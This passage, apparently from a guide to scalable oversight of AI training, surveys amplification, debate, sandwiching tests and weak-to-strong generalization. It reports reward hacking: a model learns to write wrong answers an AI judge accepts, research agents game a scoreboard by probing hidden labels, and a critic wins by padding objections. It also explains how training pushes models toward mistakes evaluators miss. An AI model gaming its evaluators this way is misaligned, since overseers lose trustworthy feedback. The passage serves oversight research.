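If an assistant has an incentive to leave something out, the developer can give another copy of the same model an incentive to mention it. The second copy has learned from the same maps, so it can point out the water main, and it would gain by doing so if it earned a reward for every valid flaw it found in route B. The developer has to keep the two copies' rewards separate. If both earned more when the evaluator approved the route, neither would gain by mentioning the main.

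The copies also should not be able to coordinate their answers. Barnes and Christiano's rules save a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. If the debater used "firm ground" to mean one thing in the first round and something more convenient in the fifth, the copy's answer will probably reveal the change. But copies can share a blind spot without communicating. If none of them treats old maps as relevant, questioning them separately won't help.

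Rewards for finding flaws also need to allow for uncertainty. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the reward goes to whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score probabilities in a way that severely punishes confident mistakes. If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability a debater gave to the actual outcome, the honest debater averages about −0.10 and the dishonest one about −0.18.

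People can also inspect subquestions at random. To make rare checks effective, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. If one of the 1,024 statements about the tunnel is false and an inspector checks 20 of them, the chance of catching the false one is about 2%, so the penalty has to be more than 51 times what the model would gain by misleading people.

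This works only if the inspector almost never makes a mistake. An inspector who wrongly rejects one sound statement in 1,000 has a 2% chance of rejecting at least one of 20. An honest model would then face the same large penalty about as often as a dishonest one. Random checks also miss omissions, such as the water main, which no subquestion mentions, so the inspector should sometimes add a question of their own, such as whether anything in the old maps would change the verdict.

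The evaluator can often do better by asking for a different kind of argument. The opening dates of 50 comparable tunnels are stronger evidence about this tunnel than a chain of 50 statements that must all be true, because a few wrong dates would hardly matter. This won't work for a tunnel unlike any built before, where the evaluator may have only the chain.

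## Testing whether assisted feedback beats unaided labels

A developer who has chosen what assistance to give labelers and guarded against omissions still doesn't know whether the assisted labels are better than the ones the same people would have given alone. Tasks that need amplification have no answer key, so developers usually test the method on a task where someone other than the labelers knows the answers.

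Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, proposed this design in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary evaluators and that of experts. The developer picks questions that experts can answer and ordinary evaluators can't. The evaluators first answer them with the model's help, without any input from the experts. The developer then compares their answers with the experts' answers. For the transit designs, people with no engineering background could use a model to estimate the costs of finished tunnels, and engineers who know those projects could check the estimates.

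Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Non-experts could chat with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions from many academic subjects and questions about long stories they had too little time to read. On both tasks, they did better than either they or the model had done alone. Current models answer most such exam questions correctly by themselves, which leaves people much less to add.

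### What to measure

The test needs to measure the accuracy of at least the evaluator alone, the model alone, and the two together. To combine them, a person can answer after seeing the model's help, or a rule can pick the person's answer on some items and the model's on others. Either way, the combination has to be more accurate than the better of the two alone. If it beats only the unaided evaluator, the developer could use the model's answers as labels without paying evaluators.

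These figures can still hide a serious loss, so the developer should also split the evaluator's accuracy by whether the model was right. Let a be the model's accuracy, q₁ the evaluator's accuracy on items the model gets right, and q₀ the evaluator's accuracy on items it gets wrong. Then

evaluator's overall accuracy = a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₀

An evaluator who copies the model every time has a q₁ of 100% and a q₀ of zero, and so has the same accuracy as the model. If the model is more accurate than the unaided evaluator, copying raises the evaluator's score. But the labels then only repeat the model's answers, so training on them rewards every mistake it makes.

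*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) names two quantities that follow from this split. The "opportunity", (1 − a) × q₀, is the share of all items that the model gets wrong and the person gets right. The "risk", a × (1 − q₁), is the share that the model gets right and the person gets wrong. A perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would beat the model's accuracy by the opportunity and the person's by the risk, so its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

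### Two candidate answers on hard questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people with GPT-5-mini on 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some questions tested expert knowledge, some needed a web search, some were about long stories, and some asked whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The researchers excluded one source on which the model was nearly perfect. On the remaining 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

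The researchers then tried two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident, including 122 in the test set. In the simpler kind, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| Questions | Unaided people | People who saw two candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All (122) | 28.4% | 38.3% |

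The score in the last row beats the model alone, which scored 37.7%, by less than one question out of 122. About two thirds of the gain over unaided people came from the 46 questions the model got right, and the gain on the others could be chance (p = 0.213). People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

For the other kind of help, the model divided each question into about nine subtasks and proposed an answer to each. People had to answer the subtasks where the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model then combined all the answers into a final one. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages for majority votes.

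| Type of question | Number | Unaided people right | Model alone right | Right with delegated subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Suspicious behaviour | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |

Fact search benefited because the questions broke down into separate lookups, and the model passed nearly half of those to people. The improvement on long stories is less useful than it looks, because the model passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to people and the result was no better than what the model produced alone.

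Delegation scored zero on the questions about suspicious behaviour. Guessing yes or no would have got about half of them right, so the score suggests that the final answers didn't address the questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model divided the task into ten subtasks about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and none about the tutor's behaviour.

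Two more correct answers out of 20 could easily be luck. The comparison may also understate how much the assistance helped, because the "unaided" people could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely entirely on AI.

### A larger study on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues adapted both kinds of help for tasks closer to real supervision of AI systems. For example, raters judged whether an AI system's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The study used 416 raters and 3,957 items from eight datasets. Three people rated each item in each of three conditions, and the most common answer counted as the human verdict. Rishub Jain led this study, the previous one and the fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, so the three are not fully independent.

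People working without help were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. In one condition, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage people from just choosing its top-ranked answer.

Overall human accuracy barely moved, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%. On the items Sonnet had got wrong, though, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Since Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, the share of all items on which people corrected it was

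- 34.7% × 36.7% = 12.7% without help
- 34.7% × 20.6% = 7.1% with help

Corrections fell from about 500 to about 280. People's accuracy on the items Sonnet had got right rose by 7.3 points, which almost made up for the loss.

| Share of all 3,957 items | Unaided | With three candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| People right, model wrong | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| People right, model right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
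| People right in total | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Right if a perfect rule chose between people and model | 78.0% | 72.4% |

A developer who looked only at overall human accuracy would conclude that the help made almost no difference. Overall accuracy is even more misleading in the other condition, where Gemini 3 Flash divided the items into subtasks. It rose by two points, to 64.5%, but human accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. As a result, the share of all items on which people corrected Gemini's errors fell from 13.2% to about 8%.

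One of the lost corrections concerned a trading program that had bought shares after several insider tips. Its report to its manager mentioned the tips, so the correct answer was that the report was not deceptive. All three unaided raters got this right. Sonnet's candidates included both answers, with a reason for each, and all three raters who saw them chose the wrong one. They were less confident than the unaided raters.

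### How far to trust the result

These comparisons are observational. The researchers collected data for the three conditions in separate studies, with different people in each condition for any given dataset, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. On the robot tasks, the unaided group had only 11 people, compared with 43 in the group with subtasks, so a few unusually careful raters could have affected the comparison.

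The split also depends on an answer the model gave separately, which may differ from the advice the rater saw. On two datasets, which together hold nearly two fifths of the items, the model could search the web when answering alone but not when helping. This probably contributed to the worst result in the study, a fall of 26.3 points on fact-search questions when people saw the three candidates.

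The subtask condition also didn't really test whether people can fill in what a model doesn't know. On the largest dataset, about cultural facts, Gemini answered 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people mostly reviewed its work. In one item from another dataset, raters had to choose the better of two replies to a user worried about streaming's effect on art. Gemini had filled in every sub-question in a way that favoured reply B. All three assisted raters chose B, whereas three unaided raters and the person in the original conversation had chosen A.

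Despite these problems, the pattern is probably real. It appeared with two models and two kinds of help. It also held for individual raters when every dataset counted equally: their accuracy on items the model got wrong was 12.6 points lower with candidate answers and 10.8 points lower with subtasks. The size of the effect is much less certain. Xu and colleagues found no such fall, but their unaided participants were right on only 19.3% of the questions the model got wrong, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

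### Keeping the corrections

The 12.7% is useful only if the developer can tell when to prefer the human answer. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for choosing between the human and model answers in each combination after seeing the test results, the resulting labels were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those from the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

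Confidence was a poor guide partly because the model was often consistently wrong. On unsafe robot tasks, all five of Sonnet's answers agreed on the wrong verdict in 39 cases that people judged correctly. The rule broke ties in the model's favour, so it discarded all 39 corrections.

When the researchers combined Gemini's answers with those of individual raters, help with subtasks lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. The combination took the model's answer most of the time, which for now limits the harm that help can do. But people's mistakes still overlapped less with a model's than another model's mistakes did. A perfect choice between Sonnet and Gemini would have been right on 74.9% of the test items, compared with at least 78.1% for either model paired with people. If help makes people repeat the model's mistakes, a better rule for choosing between their answers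 will be able to correct fewer of them.

### A test protocol

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by assigning people at random to four groups.

| Group | What people see | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The item alone | To measure what people can do by themselves |
| Unaided, equal cost | The item alone, with more time or more raters | To check whether the money would do more good without a model |
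| Aided | The item and the help | To measure the effect of the help |
| Aided, with planted errors | The item and help that the developer has altered | To measure how often people catch a mistake |

The second group matters because help takes time to read. Suppose raters earn $15 an hour, an unaided judgement takes five minutes, and an aided one takes nine minutes and uses 40 cents of computation. The aided judgement costs $2.65 and the unaided one $1.25, so a fair test compares one aided rater with two unaided raters, or with one unaided rater who has about ten and a half minutes. Extra raters can make a large difference. In the study by Xu and colleagues, taking a majority vote of unaided people raised accuracy on the hard questions from 28.4% to 35.2%. When both groups voted, showing people the two candidate answers raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, compared with 9.9 points without voting.

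Everyone should have the same access to the web and other tools, and each group that votes should have the same number of votes per item unless the extra votes are part of the equal-cost comparison. Shi and colleagues found that older data gave their unaided group about seven responses per item on one dataset, against about three in the other groups, which made the unaided group look better than it was. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because of formatting, but fewer than 0.1% of the subtask group's. That error produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks there. They corrected both problems before reporting their results.

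The reference answers have to come from people who haven't seen the assistant's output. In *EduPanel*, the study of teaching videos, a researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI system's comments. Measured against those reference scores, seeing the system's scores reduced the experts' average error by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. With references based only on the experts' blind scores, the reduction was between 0.05 and 0.10. The experts also did not do a second round without help, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

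In that study, 12 experts objected to 44% of the 26 planted wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, so a test that used only large errors would have made them look more vigilant. They seldom changed their own scores, whether or not they agreed with the system's. A developer should therefore record the final label as well as any objection, since training uses the label.

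The test needs enough items for the split. If the model is right 90% of the time, a test with 1,000 items contains only 100 on which people could correct it. Detecting a small overall gain also takes a large sample. Xu and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,500 items to detect a gain like the one in the fact-checking experiment. They found a much smaller gain, 0.4 points, and estimated that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

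Results should be reported separately for each type of task, because an average can combine large gains with large losses. In Shi and colleagues' study, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions, based on laws and medical sources, about when to treat groups of people differently. On detailed robot plans, the candidate answers raised accuracy for safe plans but lowered it from 89.7% to 81.2% for unsafe ones, which makes them a poor choice for a developer who mainly wants to catch dangerous plans.

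The split also shows where help is worth using. With the changes measured for candidate answers, a gain of 7.3 points where the model was right and a loss of 16.1 where it was wrong, help improves the labels only if

7.3a > 16.1(1 − a)

This is true when the model is right on more than about 69% of items. As with the reports of illegal posts, the threshold would differ for another task or kind of help. Evidence without a verdict did best in the first round of the fact-checking experiment, so it is a natural candidate to test next.

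That advantage disappeared once the fact-checkers had practised, so the developer needs to repeat the test, with an unaided group each time. With some new raters in every round, the developer can tell whether a change comes from the raters' experience or from a new version of the assistant.

### What a rating study leaves out

All these measurements use a fixed set of outputs. But during training, the outputs change in response to the labels, and the mistakes that remain are the ones evaluators miss.

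Suppose evaluators catch 95% of obvious mistakes and 20% of subtle ones. At first, most of the model's mistakes are obvious. Training removes many of these because they lose reward, but subtle mistakes often earn reward.

| | Obvious, per 100 mistakes | Subtle, per 100 mistakes | Share the evaluators catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 87.5% |
| After training | 10 | 90 | 27.5% |

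The evaluators and their help are the same in both rows. A study run before training would have correctly reported 87.5% for the outputs it used. Wen and colleagues found a real change of this kind in their RLHF experiments by testing evaluators on outputs from before and after training.

Xu and colleagues say that how human input holds up under such pressure is an open problem. Neither their study nor the one by Shi and colleagues trained a model on the labels it collected. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on aided labels and another on unaided labels that cost the same, then compare both on questions with expert answers. The evaluators would also have to judge new outputs from each trained copy. If the assistant is a copy of the model in training, it has to be updated for this second test, because its blind spots may have changed along with the model's.

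Before training the model, the developer can run a check that takes fewer resources. The model writes many answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the aided labels picks the highest-scoring one. Experts then grade these top-scoring answers and a set picked at random, and the developer compares how often the aided evaluators accept wrong answers in each group. A much higher rate among the top-scoring answers would be a warning that training on these labels will teach the model to exploit the evaluators' mistakes.

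## Choosing between amplification and other sources of feedback

Even where assisted labels beat unaided ones, the same budget might buy better feedback from another source. The table lists the main alternatives.

| Source of feedback | What people do | Main cost | Where it fails | Better than amplification when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, more time, more raters | Judge each output without a model's help | Skilled hours | Nobody can judge the output, or experts disagree | Experts can judge it and a few hundred labels are enough |
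| A model guided by written principles | Write the principles and check samples | Computation | The model in training exploits the judge's mistakes | The principles leave little to interpret |
| Automatic checks | Define success once | Engineering | The check misses part of the goal | The check covers nearly everything that matters |
| Real outcomes | Wait and measure | Delay, and harm from failures | Results come late or have several causes | Results come quickly and failures do little harm |
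| Easier tasks | Judge only what they can | Little beyond ordinary labelling | The lesson doesn't carry over to hard tasks | The model already has the ability and the easy tasks resemble the hard ones |
| Debate | Choose between two opposing cases | Reading time, and balanced training | The judge falls for the wrong side | The evaluator wouldn't know what to ask |

### Paying for better human judgement

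Instead of using amplification, a developer can hire experts, give them more time and ask several of them about each item. The strongest reason to do this is that no AI assistant can bias the label. A copy of the model may overlook the same problem as the model it is helping to judge, whereas an expert's knowledge comes from elsewhere. The developer also doesn't have to test and update an assistant. Where experts can do the task, any test of amplification has to use their labels as the standard anyway.

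The protection is incomplete because the output itself can still mislead an expert, as it misled less expert judges in the RLHF experiments, and because experts may consult a model without saying so. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories, requires time-tracking software partly to stop contractors from using AI to criticise AI. Its spokeswoman said some had done this, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

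Expert time is expensive. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on pay for training AI, gives Mercor's average rate as $111 an hour, compared with $31 for an average AI trainer. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. Experts are scarce even at these rates, and Mercor's chief executive says that laboratories want three to four times as many as the company can supply.

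Hard judgements also take a long time. In the *GDPval* benchmark (2025), experts took more than an hour on average for each comparison of professional work. At Mercor's average rate, 10,000 such comparisons would cost over $1.1 million. But pay varies a great deal. The licensed physicians in *ProMedical* (2026) received $4 for each comparison of two medical answers, which took them about 30 minutes.

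The *GDPval* experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If each comparison had a right answer and experts made mistakes independently, one expert would be right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92%. The extra two experts would be worth paying for. But if the experts disagreed because they value different things in a piece of work, a majority vote would only hide the disagreement.

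For some tasks, better experts don't exist. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk writes problems for Surge AI, another supplier of training data. Dagens PS reports that he writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then watches ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. Amplification makes more sense when even the best available person can't judge the whole output, or when the developer needs far more labels than experts can supply. Amplification also combines well with expert feedback, since a developer can pay an engineer to check only the subanswers the verdict depends on.

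### A model that applies written principles

In constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, people write a set of principles and a model uses them to judge outputs. Training on these judgments is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People no longer judge each output, so the developer can collect as many judgments as the computing budget allows.

Models can apply detailed criteria fairly well, at least in medicine. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 scoring decisions. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), which used harder material, a model's agreement with three experts averaged 80.1%.

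Writing the criteria still takes expert time. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates that a set of scoring criteria costs $29.50 when clinicians write it, assuming $100 an hour, while a model could write one for two cents. But if a model both writes and applies the criteria, people no longer decide what counts as good.

Those three studies measured agreement on fixed outputs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a model trains against such a judge. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging whether each answer was right. They used the known correct answers only to measure progress.

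The trained model's accuracy peaked early and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The model had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. A weaker judge made this happen sooner. A developer without the correct answers would have seen only the rising reward and could not have known when to stop training.

Amplification carries a similar risk when it trains against a reward model, so the evaluator has to keep judging new outputs. Jain and colleagues argue that people will also remain necessary because their values keep changing and because they are, by definition, more accurate on questions about what people want.

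So AI feedback suits rules such as "cite a source for every figure", but a rule such as "weigh disruption fairly" leaves the important decision to the judging model. The city could replace that rule with an explicit weight for each month of road closures, but someone would have to choose the weight and might need help understanding its implications.

### Automatic checks and real outcomes

With tests and proof checkers, people define success once, and each check after that takes very little effort. Persuasive writing cannot make a failing program pass its tests. In the mathematics experiment, training with feedback from a program that compared final answers with the correct ones reached a peak accuracy of 77.3% on new problems, compared with 72.6% with feedback from the AI judge.

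The weakness of such checks is that a model can earn reward while failing at whatever they don't test. When the programs described earlier earned reward for passing two simple tests, they became more convincing but not much more correct. A proof checker leaves out less because it examines every step, but a person still has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the real requirement. Even a correct check doesn't guarantee that the model learns a method that works on new problems. Kenton and colleagues found a larger gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones with the answer checker than with the AI judge.

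Real outcomes are harder to game when they measure the goal itself. In the shopping study, ratings given after a simulated purchase produced a much more useful chatbot than immediate ratings. But some outcomes are too harmful to wait for. In his 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike gives the example of asking whether an agent's actions harmed a person, which people would not want to find out by letting the agent continue.

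Some outcomes have too many causes to be good feedback. A new rail line may attract few passengers because of a recession, so if a model designed the line and was rewarded according to passenger numbers, its reward would depend partly on luck. Outcomes are a better choice than amplification when reliable results arrive within weeks and failures do little harm.

### Learning from easier tasks

Leike divides research on supervising difficult tasks into two directions. One is to help the supervisor, through methods such as amplification, criticism and debate. The other is to supervise only the tasks that people can judge and rely on the model to generalise what it learns to harder tasks. For the transit designs, people could train a model to compare single bus routes and hope that it also compares whole networks well.

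Training a model on tasks people can judge, and relying on it to generalize to harder ones, requires much less of people because they need neither an assistant nor a way to divide the harder task. But if the model fails to generalize, they may not find out, since they can't judge its results on the harder task. For example, a model trained on single bus routes could learn to prefer whichever route is cheaper, a rule that works on most of the training examples but fails badly on a whole network.

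Burns and colleagues made this problem measurable in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model, the teacher, on half of a set of correctly labelled examples and had it label the other half. A larger model, the student, then trained on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. The usual score for such an experiment is the performance gap recovered:

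PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and correct labels would have brought the student to 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

Students outperformed their teachers on a range of language tasks, even when the student had used 10,000 times as much pretraining compute. But they hardly improved on their teachers in reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF. Leike took this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF will stop drawing out a model's full ability once the model is more capable than its raters. He added that the argument is only an analogy, because people differ from small models.

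In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents searched for better methods. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. One of those methods, which trained the student to write criticisms that would help the teacher, belonged to Leike's other direction.

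Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days running their own experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how the two best methods scored on other tasks.

| Task | Agents' best method | Agents' second-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Programming | 0.47 | Made the student worse |

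These are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents could submit predictions on the chat task as often as they liked and see the score each time. Some recovered hidden labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On the programming task, agents ran the code against tests and got the answer from the results, without using the teacher's labels. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found, but the researchers had not predicted any of it.

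The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method uses the student's own opinion to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, then corrects the labels before training. It had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, but on Sonnet 4 the gain was half a point, which could be noise. The researchers suspect they didn't ask the model for its opinion in a good enough way.

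The study shows that a student can sometimes recover nearly all of its ability from poor labels. It provides less evidence about tasks beyond human judgement, because the agents needed correct answers to find out which methods worked. A model also can't learn from easy tasks how a particular city weighs fares against speed if none of those tasks involve that trade-off. A developer can use both approaches, with amplification supplying more accurate labels on harder examples so that the model doesn't have to generalise as far.

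### Debate

In amplification, H chooses the subquestions and copies of X answer them, ideally with no reward that depends on the verdict. In debate, each of two models decides what to bring up, answers its opponent's points, and is rewarded if the judge chooses its side. A judge comparing the tunnel routes would not need to think to ask about old maps, because the model arguing against route B would gain by mentioning the water main. But one side always stands to gain by misleading the judge, sometimes with obfuscated arguments.

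Early experiments on debate with human judges gave mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that in 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about a text. In 2023, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. That setting may have tested debaters' ability to find evidence more than judges' ability to weigh it.

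Two later experiments studied factual disputes on which people already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The judges assessed claims after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft, using Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters.

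| Experiment | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate mainly kept judges who were already right from being misled. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Sceptics were also more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but that difference could be due to chance.

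The newer result is weaker than its 16-point gain suggests. The judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, and only about 92 people took part in that condition, judging from the percentages. A group that size would reach 57.6% by guessing about one time in eleven. Grouping judges and weighting each vote by the judge's confidence worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

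A single adviser who is assigned the wrong side half the time is also a weak baseline for debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many human errors in such sessions came from advisers hiding the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a finding that stronger advisers make judges less accurate, because judges agree with them more often. Amplification aims for assistants that answer honestly, and neither experiment compared debate with such assistants. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people did no better with two opposing outputs than with no assistant.

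When models are the judges, debate helps only under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems. An adviser defended its own answer, and a critic could agree or disagree. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. One criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

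Kenton and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that debate can improve training. They added a critic to the mathematics experiment and trained the same model in both roles. The judge voted eight times on each answer. If six votes favoured the answer, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap to the 77.3% achieved by training on correct answers.

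The setup worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right. The judge was a model throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a human judge would do as well.

Leike describes a related method in which the two sides never answer each other. An honest model tries to solve school mathematics problems, a "sneaky" one tries to write convincing wrong solutions, and a small model learns to tell their solutions apart. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions faster and more accurately. Training the honest model for correctness alone made their judgements worse. However, the easily checked model solved fewer problems than it could have. For amplification, this suggests training the assistant to give subanswers that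 H can check quickly, perhaps after working out the answer in its own way.

### What laboratories report using

The clearest evidence of current practice is about direct labelling and AI feedback. Mint names OpenAI and Anthropic among Mercor's clients, and Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays its experts over $4 million a day. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that human input is used "today" to train and evaluate AI raters. Leike said in 2024 that models were already used as reward models, as judges in constitutional AI, and to monitor other models after release.

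The laboratories have studied assisted human feedback, but there is much less evidence that they use it regularly. DeepMind's debate-trained model and its fact-checking assistant were both experiments. Anthropic's trial on Sonnet 4 used production equipment, but it tested generalisation and found no clear gain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also reports a lack of documented production use, although laboratories don't publish everything they do.

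Jain and colleagues want to combine people and AI raters even after models surpass human experts. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will help train automated researchers on work that has no simple score. Kenton and colleagues think laboratories might naturally use each generation of models to judge the next. Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has suggested using several judges in debates, and their own voting result gives that idea some support.

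### Three worked choices

Suppose a model rewrites 3,000 lines of a city's ticketing software. Automatic checks should come first, including some tests that the model can neither read nor change. A critic can then point to specific lines, preferably with an input that a reviewer can run to see the program fail. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings, a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points. But according to Leike, when OpenAI gave people a critic and didn't let them run the code, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. An experienced engineer should also spend an hour or two checking how the changed parts interact, which would cost perhaps $110 to $220 at Mercor's average rate. Full amplification becomes worthwhile only if the change is too large for that engineer to follow.

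The results of Jain and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the labeling work for a report with 200 factual claims. Their assistant was unsure about 15% of sentences, which here would be 29 claims. People shown the evidence judged about 15 hard sentences an hour, so five verdicts on each of the 29 claims would take around ten hours. Five unaided verdicts on all 200 claims would take 40 hours and, at the accuracies in that study, leave about 39 wrong labels, compared with 17 using the assistant. About 13 of those 17 would be among the claims the assistant was confident about, so the developer should use part of the 30 hours saved to check a random sample of those claims. Experienced fact-checkers may not need the evidence display.

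No automatic test can settle the choice between two transit policies, and the outcome is ten years away. Experts can judge parts of it, but an engineer has no special authority on whose street the city should dig up. Amplification is the most natural framework here, and the other sources can fill in parts of it. Copies of the model can collect costs and passenger forecasts, and the developer can test the copies' methods on finished projects. Engineers can check the few figures that would change the ranking. Another copy can argue against each policy, in case everyone has overlooked something like the water main.

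The people the city has chosen to make value judgements, such as its council, should make them with the consequences of each option laid out. If the ranking depends on the discount rate, as in the earlier example, the label should record the ranking at each rate, and the model should learn from the ranking at the rate the council chooses.
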